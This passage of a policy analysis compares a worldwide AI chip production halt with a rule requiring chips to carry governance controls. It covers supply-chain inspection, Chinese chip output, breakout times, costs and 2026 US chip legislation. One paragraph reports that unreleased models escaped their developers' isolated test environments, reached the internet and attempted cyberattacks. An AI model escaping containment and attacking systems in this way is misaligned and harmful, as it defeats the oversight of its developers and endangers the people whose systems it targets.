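Battleships were easy to count, took years to build and could not operate in secret. The largest AI data centers are similar in these ways, but a cluster of 100 chips is not. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, but not the number, so the navies competed to build cruisers just under the limit. Article V might have the same weakness, because exempting clusters of up to 16 H100e would give people a similar reason to build many clusters of exactly that size.

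Negotiations over a fissile material cutoff treaty show that disagreements about existing stocks can go unresolved. The treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate for negotiations. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who drew up the mandate, reported that countries disagreed about whether the treaty should cover material they had already made, and the mandate left the question open.

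Pakistan later blocked the negotiations, which require consensus. It objected that a ban on new production alone would make India's larger stock a permanent advantage. China could raise the same objection to a worldwide halt in chip production, since the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute.

This kind of dispute is easier to settle for chips than for plutonium because chips wear out much sooner. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a ban on producing it would leave existing stocks almost untouched for centuries. Most AI chips will probably fail within a decade or so. Countries that could not agree on what to do with old chips could still stop making new ones, and the advantage of the country with the most chips would gradually disappear as its chips failed.

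## Could production controls be enforced, and who could make chips anyway?

A government can confirm from outside that a rival has closed a chip factory. But most factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones and computers, so a halt that let phone and computer chip production continue would need inspectors inside. A rule allowing only governance-enabled chips would need the same inspectors plus a reliable way to check the controls in each chip, which nobody has yet. China is best placed to keep making AI chips without American or allied suppliers. Its largest producer makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, but that producer's yearly output is already enough for one of today's largest training runs.

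### From design to server

Nvidia designs most AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. That is roughly 60% to 80% of the industry's likely total of 30 million to 40 million H100e. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. None of these four companies owns a chip factory.

Companies that design AI chips send the designs to a contract manufacturer, whose factory (or "fab") builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines project the pattern for each layer from a plate called a mask. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Customers receive wafers full of identical rectangular circuits, called dies, which machines then cut apart.

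The Taiwanese company TSMC earned nearly three-quarters of world revenue from contract chipmaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity for the most advanced ones.

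The die that does the arithmetic needs very fast memory beside it. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Samsung may have taken the lead since then. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

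Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one chip, and virtually all high-end AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Foxconn, the world's largest contract electronics maker, and its competitors then build the chips into servers. Foxconn has been building factories in Mexico and Texas to make servers for Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). Assembly is therefore spreading to more countries, while the earlier stages stay concentrated.

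| Stage | Main companies | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China | Whether the design exceeds a speed limit or includes the approved controls |
| Lithography | ASML | Where each machine is and how many wafers it has processed |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC; SMIC in China | Masks, the size of the dies, and the number of wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | How many stacks each company made and who bought them |
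| Packaging | TSMC | How many dies and stacks went in and how many chips came out |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and competitors | Serial numbers and destinations |

Inspectors could catch a false count at one stage by comparing it with the count at the next. An Nvidia Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a packaging plant received 800,000 stacks and shipped 90,000 of these chips, it would have to explain 80,000 stacks, enough for another 10,000 chips. Some packages fail, and Epoch AI assumes that 20% do in its model of Huawei's production. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the failed packages and watch workers destroy them.

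### Checking that a fab makes no AI chips

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues at MIRI rated how ready the technology was for various ways of restricting AI. They gave their highest rating to closing fabs in a way that others can verify, and to spotting the construction of new ones. They gave a "medium" rating, meaning that significant work is needed, to inspecting fabs that stay open and to controlling chipmaking equipment. Checking that new chips contain the required controls got the lowest rating, which they used for technology without a working prototype. They called all the ratings preliminary.

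The high rating applies to a fab that stops completely, and governments would be reluctant to stop every fab that can make AI chips. TSMC makes phone and laptop processors with the same process families as Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that phone chips at SMIC compete for production capacity with AI chips from Huawei and the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon. A halt that let people keep buying new phones would therefore depend on inspections inside fabs, which Barnett and colleagues considered harder.

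Such inspections look feasible because phone chips and AI chips differ physically. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor covers 137 square millimetres, while the largest die that one lithography exposure can print covers about 850. A standard wafer holds more than 400 of the phone dies but only about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, so an inspector could tell the wafers apart at a glance. A company could try to hide AI chips by dividing them into smaller dies. Huawei has already done this for other reasons in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, which uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Inspectors would therefore also need to examine the masks and make sure that the fab had no second set.

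They would also have to watch nearly all production. Suppose a wafer yields 50 good dies, enough for 25 B300s with the computing power of about 62 H100s. A training run of the size likely in late 2026 would need 650,000 H100e, or around 10,400 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs made almost 1.1 million wafers with comparable processes in the last quarter of 2025. A fab owner could get enough chips for that run by diverting 1% of one quarter's wafers.

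Memory and packaging may be better places to enforce a halt. Phones don't use HBM, so governments could close every HBM production line without stopping phone production. But Huawei has shown a way around this. The version of the Ascend 950 that makes up half of its expected 2026 output probably uses a slower kind of memory, similar to that in phones. This version moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM, so it is worse at generating text but does arithmetic just as fast.

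Graphics cards pose a similar problem. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a card for professional workstations, has about the same arithmetic and memory speeds as that Huawei chip. It can perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000, twice the threshold that AI 2027 uses to define an AI chip. If lawmakers exempted workstation cards from a halt, fabs could still make chips about as fast as China's newest AI chips.

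A halt also has to cover unfinished chips. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip ships. If production were running at 10 million H100 equivalents a quarter and packaging plants kept working after the fabs stopped, they would turn those ten weeks of wafers into another 7.7 million H100 equivalents.

### Checking that every chip is governed

Under a governed-chip rule, a fab could make ungoverned chips alongside the approved ones, so inspectors would still have to account for wafers, memory and failed chips. Violations would be harder to notice than during a halt, when any large AI die would be evidence of one. The plant would be legally making millions of large AI dies, with the workers, masks and memory that ungoverned chips also need.

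They would then have to confirm that each chip contained working controls. They would have to take sample chips apart, compare the approved design with the masks, and watch the factory load secret keys into the chips to make sure nobody copied the keys.

Taking apart a random sample of chips is a good way to find out whether a factory has left the controls out of some of them. It works poorly for finding a flaw that someone has put in the approved design, because every chip in the sample would have that flaw and match the plans. The flaw could also be tiny, since one of the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design would use only about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors.

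Inspectors would need access to some of the chip industry's most valuable secrets, and they would have to repeat their inspection for each new chip. Nvidia introduces a new design almost every year. A government could approve only a few designs, which would give inspectors more time but make a flaw in any of those designs more dangerous.

MIRI's low rating may become outdated. Barnett and colleagues gave the same rating to tracking chips through hardware features, and Nvidia has since introduced software that does part of this. But the software locates the chips of cooperative customers, which is much easier than proving to a hostile government that a chip has no hidden way around its controls.

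### How much China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the estimate's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

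Huawei has more demand for its AI chips than it can meet. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company could not satisfy its customers and had raised the price of one chip by 60%. Other Chinese designers are growing too. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers.

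Equipment is part of the problem. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

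Even so, SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Huawei can use. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of a fab's phone dies work. With the same density of defects, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, or around 50 per wafer. That is enough for 25 Ascend 950s, which have the computing power of 13 H100s. The fab would need about 50,000 wafers to make the equivalent of 650,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. According to The Decoder, Huawei is also building its own fabs, which could soon match SMIC's capacity. Inspectors who visited only SMIC could then miss half of China's advanced production.

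Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use HBM made in China. About 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

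### Checking an earlier forecast

McGuire wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. McGuire forecast that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia. The best-known figure, that Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, comes from a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The central scenario assumed half as many chips and put Huawei at 1%.

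| | McGuire, central | McGuire, generous | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 3% | 4% | Under 4% |

Huawei has done better than McGuire's central scenario and about as well as the generous one. The forecast of 2% for 2027 still looks reasonable, and may be too high if Huawei cannot replace its stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI agrees with McGuire that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027.

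Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan instead writes that "the effective gap is narrowing", according to The Straits Times, because Huawei is improving packaging, software and the links between chips. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system this year, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. This could partly make up for the weakness of each chip, but Huawei has not published the figures outsiders need to judge how well data moves through the system. Huawei also compares somewhat better on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output, measured by memory speed, to reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 with Chinese HBM.

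Huawei's chips also appear to perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that an older Ascend chip performed 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's to run the finished models.

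Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's makes sense for export controls, which are meant to keep the United States ahead, but Huawei's absolute output matters more for a production halt. Its 880,000 H100e for 2026 would be enough for one of the largest training runs, which needs 650,000, if its software can handle the job. If the rest of the world stopped production and China did not, Huawei's 1% would also become nearly all of the world's new AI compute.

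The effect of continued Chinese production would be small at first but could become large within four years. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. If the rest of the world had halted production with 60 million H100e and lost 5% of them each year, about 49 million would remain by the end of 2030. One year of Chinese production would then equal between about a quarter and just over a third of that stock.

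### How quickly a state could start again

Breakout time depends mostly on what the state still has when it decides to break the rules. Epoch AI assumes that turning a blank memory wafer into a finished AI chip takes five months, of which packaging takes only about two. The table gives rough minimum times to produce the first new chips. The estimate for a new fab is based on TSMC's first Arizona fab, where construction started in 2021 and volume production in late 2024.

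| What the state has | Time to first new chips |
|---|---|
| Finished dies, memory and a packaging line | 2 months |
| Working fabs and trained staff | 5 months, plus time to restart the machines |
| Access to equipment makers, but no fab | 3 to 4 years |
| No access to advanced equipment | Longer, unless it has older fabs |

A state also needs enough chips to be worth the risk. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would take nine months to make 650,000 H100e. With another five months for the first chips and three for training, breakout would take about 17 months. The global industry, at 10 million H100e a quarter, makes that many in six days.

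However, no country could restart the global industry alone. Taiwan has the leading fabs and packaging plants but relies on South Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. China is the exception because export controls have pushed it to build every stage of production at home. The controls have kept Chinese output low, but a self-sufficient industry would be the hardest kind to restrain under a later agreement.

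Older fabs would shorten the time a state needs to break out of an agreement. SMIC makes its AI chips without EUV machines, so a halt that covered only fabs with EUV would not cover SMIC. Nvidia made the A100 with a similar generation of technology in 2020. A state would need about 2 million A100s to match 650,000 H100s, and the chips alone would draw more than 800 megawatts. That much power use would make the data center easy to find, but a state that had openly left an agreement might not care.

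Stockpiling could make a breakout faster still. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last few months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and it has supported much of Huawei's production since. Huawei had also obtained dies from TSMC by buying through another company. McGuire estimates that it got nearly 3 million, enough for about 1.5 million chips with two dies each.

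These purchases show that a rule covering only finished chips would leave a large gap. A government expecting a halt could store dies and memory separately, declare no AI chips, and package the parts later. Inspectors would have to count wafers, dies and memory stacks from the day governments announced the rule. Ordinary commercial inventory would complicate the count. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost. Epoch AI cites a report that the company had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, mainly for Chinese customers. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that stock alone would have been enough for one of the largest training runs.

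Governments could lengthen breakout time by removing critical parts from idle fabs, or by limiting equipment and output as Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would. But current equipment controls have gaps. China can still legally buy many of the machines that bond one die on top of another, and Huawei hopes to use this kind of bonding to build denser chips without EUV. Besi, a leading maker of such machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

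### Why buyers might turn to ungoverned chips

If only the United States and its allies required controls, some customers would look for chips without them. A cloud company might worry about losing its licences in a diplomatic dispute, or about revealing what its customers do. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and the Chinese government supports a campaign to export the country's AI technology.

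For now, Huawei has few chips to sell to buyers who want to avoid governed ones. If the buyers of a tenth of the 40 million H100e sold each year wanted to avoid governed chips, they would need 4 million H100e. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would meet less than a quarter of that, and Chinese customers already want more than it can make. McGuire found no evidence of any Chinese-owned data center abroad with a large cluster of AI chips.

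Nvidia's chips are also better value for much of the work. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and the faster version of Huawei's Ascend 950 about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, so many buyers would probably accept some inconvenience to get it. But the two chips provide about the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running models. Buyers who mainly want to run models could therefore switch to Huawei more easily once it had enough chips.

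A one-sided halt would give buyers a much stronger reason to switch suppliers, because they could no longer buy new Nvidia chips. Even slow chips would sell at high prices, and Chinese memory makers would have more money and more reason to expand. Under a one-sided governed-chip rule, Nvidia would keep competing with Huawei, which would limit these effects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, a Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in only about six months. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

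### Who would trust a foreign switch?

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and days later published a statement opposing all kill switches.

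McGuire thinks China's refusal of chips such as the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies badly needed more compute and the government wanted access to better chips. Later events fit this explanation less well. The United States approved the much faster H200, yet Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. American licensing conditions may be part of the reason. But China is also trying to become self-sufficient, which gives it reason to discourage foreign chips whether or not it believes they contain a backdoor.

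A governed-chip rule would make these suspicions harder to answer. Nvidia can now tell Chinese customers that its chips have no off-switch. If the law required one, the company would have to persuade them that nobody could misuse it. Nvidia's decision to require location software for some cloud companies abroad may already have made its assurances less convincing in Beijing, even though the software includes no off-switch.

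Publishing the designs, as CNAS suggests, could reassure a government able to take chips apart, but it would not settle who holds the keys. Under Petrie's proposal for joint signatures, Chinese officials could hold enough keys to prevent the United States from changing the rules alone, but they would still depend on others for new licences. If they could issue licences for chips in China themselves, the United States could not stop those chips.

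The United States would have the opposite worry about governed chips made in China, that the Chinese government could secretly switch the controls off. Each country could make its own chips to a shared design and let the other's inspectors into its fabs, but both would then depend on being able to find hidden flaws, the task that MIRI rated least ready. A halt would avoid that problem because there would be no new AI chips to trust.

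## What would each option cost, and would governments accept it?

A production halt would cost far more than a governed-chip rule, because it would shut down an industry that sells several hundred billion dollars' worth of AI chips a year. But a governed-chip rule would give whoever controlled the licences power over everyone who used the chips. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has adopted either measure. Congress is close to requiring companies to track the AI chips they export, mainly to keep the chips out of China.

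### What a halt would cost

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At $40,000 each, Epoch's assumed price for a B300, they would sell for about $236 billion, or roughly $10,000 per H100e. At $10,000 per H100e, the whole industry's likely output of 30 million to 40 million H100e would be worth $300 billion to $400 billion. A halt would end those sales, and the annual loss would be larger if the industry would otherwise have kept growing.

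Companies have also borrowed and spent heavily because they expect more chips. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. TeraWulf, a data center company, plans to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky for Anthropic. After cooling and other equipment, that could power B200s with the computing power of about 420,000 H100s. If a halt began before the chips arrived, TeraWulf would owe $5 billion on a nearly empty building. It could try to install older chips, but most of those are already installed elsewhere.

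Taiwan and South Korea would lose more than most countries. TSMC could use some of its idle machines to make phone and laptop chips, but demand for those chips would not rise to fill the gap. Bernstein estimates Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined revenue from high-bandwidth memory at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $65 billion. Almost all of that depends on AI chips, although the two companies could probably convert some production lines to ordinary memory.

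People who use AI would keep the models they have now. They would probably pay more at first, because demand for model output was already growing faster than the capacity to produce it. Better methods would later reduce the cost of running a model of a given ability, even without new chips. The greater loss, which nobody can reliably estimate, would be the medical, scientific and commercial uses that came years late or never because they needed more compute.

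Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, even though it would let factories keep making chips. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they say many experts put the chance at around that level. Anyone who thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to accept a measure that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

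### Who would gain from a halt

A halt would help the companies that own existing chips by making those chips more valuable. An H100 rented out constantly at $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year. If scarcity doubled the price, the equivalent of 5 million H100s that Google owned at the end of 2025 would be worth an extra $88 billion a year. For the five American companies that owned 71% of the world's compute, the gain would be about $250 billion a year. They use many of the chips themselves, so they would not collect all of this as rent, but a newcomer would have to pay the higher price for every chip it used.

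Critics can therefore object that a halt would protect today's leaders from competition. A start-up with a better idea could not buy its own chips, and a government that had not yet built a data center could no longer get the chips for one. Countries other than the United States and China have nearly four-fifths of the world's people but have received only about 18% of the compute sold since 2022. A halt would roughly freeze that share. Under a governed-chip rule, those countries could still buy chips if the licensing authority approved.

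Governments could offset some of this by deciding who gets to use the chips. If large owners had to rent 5% of a stock of 50 million H100e to universities, hospitals and poorer countries at the price before the halt, those groups would have 2.5 million H100e, over 40% more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A tax on the owners' extra profits could help compensate chipmakers and their workers. These rules would be fairly easy to enforce because a few companies own most of the chips.

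They would also create new problems. Officials would have to choose among applicants, and the owners would lobby for exemptions. Sharing compute more widely would give more groups enough of it for dangerous work, since 2.5 million H100e could support 38 simultaneous training runs on the scale of Grok 4. Governments would have to check what the recipients did with their share. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for their treaty, which would offer countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join.

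### What a governed-chip rule would cost

The controls themselves might be cheap. The security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If all the controls together added 1% to the price of AI chips, buyers would pay an extra $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

Delay could cost much more. Factories could not sell a new design until inspectors had approved its controls, so a three-month delay in approving the first governed chips would amount to a three-month halt. At the production rate expected for late 2026, that would hold up about 10 million H100e, worth around $100 billion.

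Cloud companies and their customers would lose the most privacy, especially if chips had to report what they computed. Smaller businesses would find the paperwork harder to handle than Amazon or Microsoft would. Nvidia's new compliance programme already affects firms that sell its chips in Southeast Asia. According to Martin, one of them is International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up a regional hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026.

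The political risks are harder to measure. An authority that could refuse licences could stop a smuggler or a reckless developer, but it could also punish a company that criticised the government or put pressure on an ally in a trade dispute. The recent history of American export controls gives some reason for concern. A Commerce Department regulation of November 2026 gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion to decide which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm Lutnick ran before handing it to his sons, has worked with Southeast Asian data center companies that serve Chinese clients (summarised in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc, 2026).

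Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau running it. This doesn't prove that anyone made an improper decision. But a licensing authority for governed chips would make similar decisions about far more buyers, including domestic ones, and if it refused a license, chips that people already owned would stop working.

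Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would make abuse harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. They argue that advanced AI could give a government or company extreme power through surveillance, propaganda and automated policing. Their estimates of both risks are guesses, and which is greater probably depends on who runs the licensing authority.

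### What the different camps want

Some AI safety advocates want to go further than a halt and dismantle the supply chain, by having governments close the most advanced fabs and remove the AI chips already in use. They fear that if chips keep spreading, dangerous AI will become so cheap that governments will feel they have to monitor everyone's computer use. They think consumers would give up little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

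They suggest that governments could compensate the companies and buy back chips, perhaps at well above the market price. At $10,000 per H100e, 50 million H100e would cost about $500 billion before any premium. Unlike a production halt, this plan would reduce the stock of chips, but it would inevitably miss some. Its supporters concede that it becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

MIRI's preferred treaty would cost less because it would keep both factories and chips running under supervision. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt it soon because they think the political will does not yet exist, but they describe smaller steps that could lead to the treaty. As a sign of public support, they cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and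 scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Most American supporters of chip controls want the United States to stay ahead of China, and many would be happy for American AI to advance as fast as possible. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) argues that export controls exist to protect America's strategic advantages even when that means losing sales. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) says that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China can use. These arguments support location checks on exported chips but not limits on chips at home, and they count against a halt that would apply to American companies.

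According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of tough chip controls believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that this would be both powerful and dangerous. They therefore think the United States should slow its leading developers, but only if chip controls slow China at the same time.

Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry see little need to slow down, because they regard AI that improves AI as another step in ordinary progress. They also argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that continued sales would keep it dependent on American technology.

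### The dispute over slowing down

These disagreements became urgent in September 2026. Several unreleased models had broken out of their developers' isolated test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for the industry to slow frontier AI development.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an AI slowdown, and President Trump rejected it within days, saying that America had to stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). At a summit in New Delhi the same weekend, Chinese President Xi Jinping offered developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Amodei conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify.

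The US government acted on China's access to chips in November, but not on the pace of American AI. Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and their leaders presented the result as a rejection of corruption and an overly powerful technology lobby. Within a week, leaks about Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia and its suspected ties to Chinese intelligence turned chip smuggling into a national scandal. China denies the intelligence link. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board but later returned.

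On November 16, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a regulation that Rhodium Group calls the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. It bars Chinese developers from renting American chips in data centers outside China, which they had been doing legally. It also requires licences for five countries where the risk of smuggling is high and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A week later, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its list of restricted buyers.

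The administration was less enthusiastic about new laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 15 that the government already had all the rules it needed and that "we just need them enforced".

### What Congress is close to passing

Congressional leaders still agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill with all three measures on December 8, and that the House could vote that week.

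Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what each bill would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would make companies keep track of the advanced AI chips they export, by checking either the chips' location or inventories.
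- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and would give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Of these bills, the Chip Security Act comes closest to a governed-chip rule, but it falls far short because it covers only exported chips. Most AI chips stay in the United States, so if recent patterns continued, the act would cover little more than a quarter of new compute.

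The Chip Security Act may not require any controls in the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows the required "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that unless audits were random or at very short notice, a company could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so it could require something stronger.

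The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, by which time factories would have made at least another 40 million H100e. It also referred to techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Read literally, that would not oblige companies to adopt better controls invented later. The final text may differ.

Even these modest measures met strong opposition. In 2025 Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, told Huang in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia now earns about $2.4 billion a quarter from less advanced chips in China. Over a year, that is roughly 4% of what its entire 2026 output might sell for. A production halt would threaten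 nearly all of its revenue, so it would probably provoke a much larger campaign, joined by cloud companies, suppliers and bondholders.

### Could threats bring China to an agreement?

China opposes the American measures. In July 2026, after reports that Congress would add the three bills to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu also told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement concerned export controls aimed at China, so it does not show how China would respond to limits that applied to both countries.

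In October, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) set out a proposal by Salib and Simon Goldstein for getting such limits. They think China will reject any deal to slow AI development if it would be left permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade with China to encourage a deal that binds both sides. The Chinese government would then have to weigh a shared slowdown against a race in which it had even fewer chips.

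A worldwide production halt would preserve America's roughly sevenfold lead in compute until existing chips wore out. China would find it easier to accept a common limit on training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because both countries could train up to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI, which might make the US government less willing to accept it.

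Rhodium Group's forecasts give some idea of how much pressure the United States could apply. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. One scenario assumes that Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. The other assumes an end to H200 exports and strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access. The table shows the ratio of US to Chinese compute in each scenario.

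| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access for China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grew slowly, strict enforcement would leave China with less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have in 2030, assuming the American stock was the same in both cases. If production grew quickly, China would still have about 60%. The main weakness of the throttling proposal is that its effect depends on how much China's own factories produce, and a threat to cut off foreign chips gives China a strong reason to expand them. The threat would therefore be most effective in the next year or two, and would probably weaken each time the United States used it.

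The United States may also have little trade with China left to restrict. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under licence, and the November regulation restricts rented compute abroad. Chipmaking equipment is one of the few large categories left. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, but the MATCH Act would restrict equipment sales as well.

A threat also works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. The defence bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months whether or not China accepted limits on AI. During that time, a president who wanted to offer those chips in return for an agreement would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.
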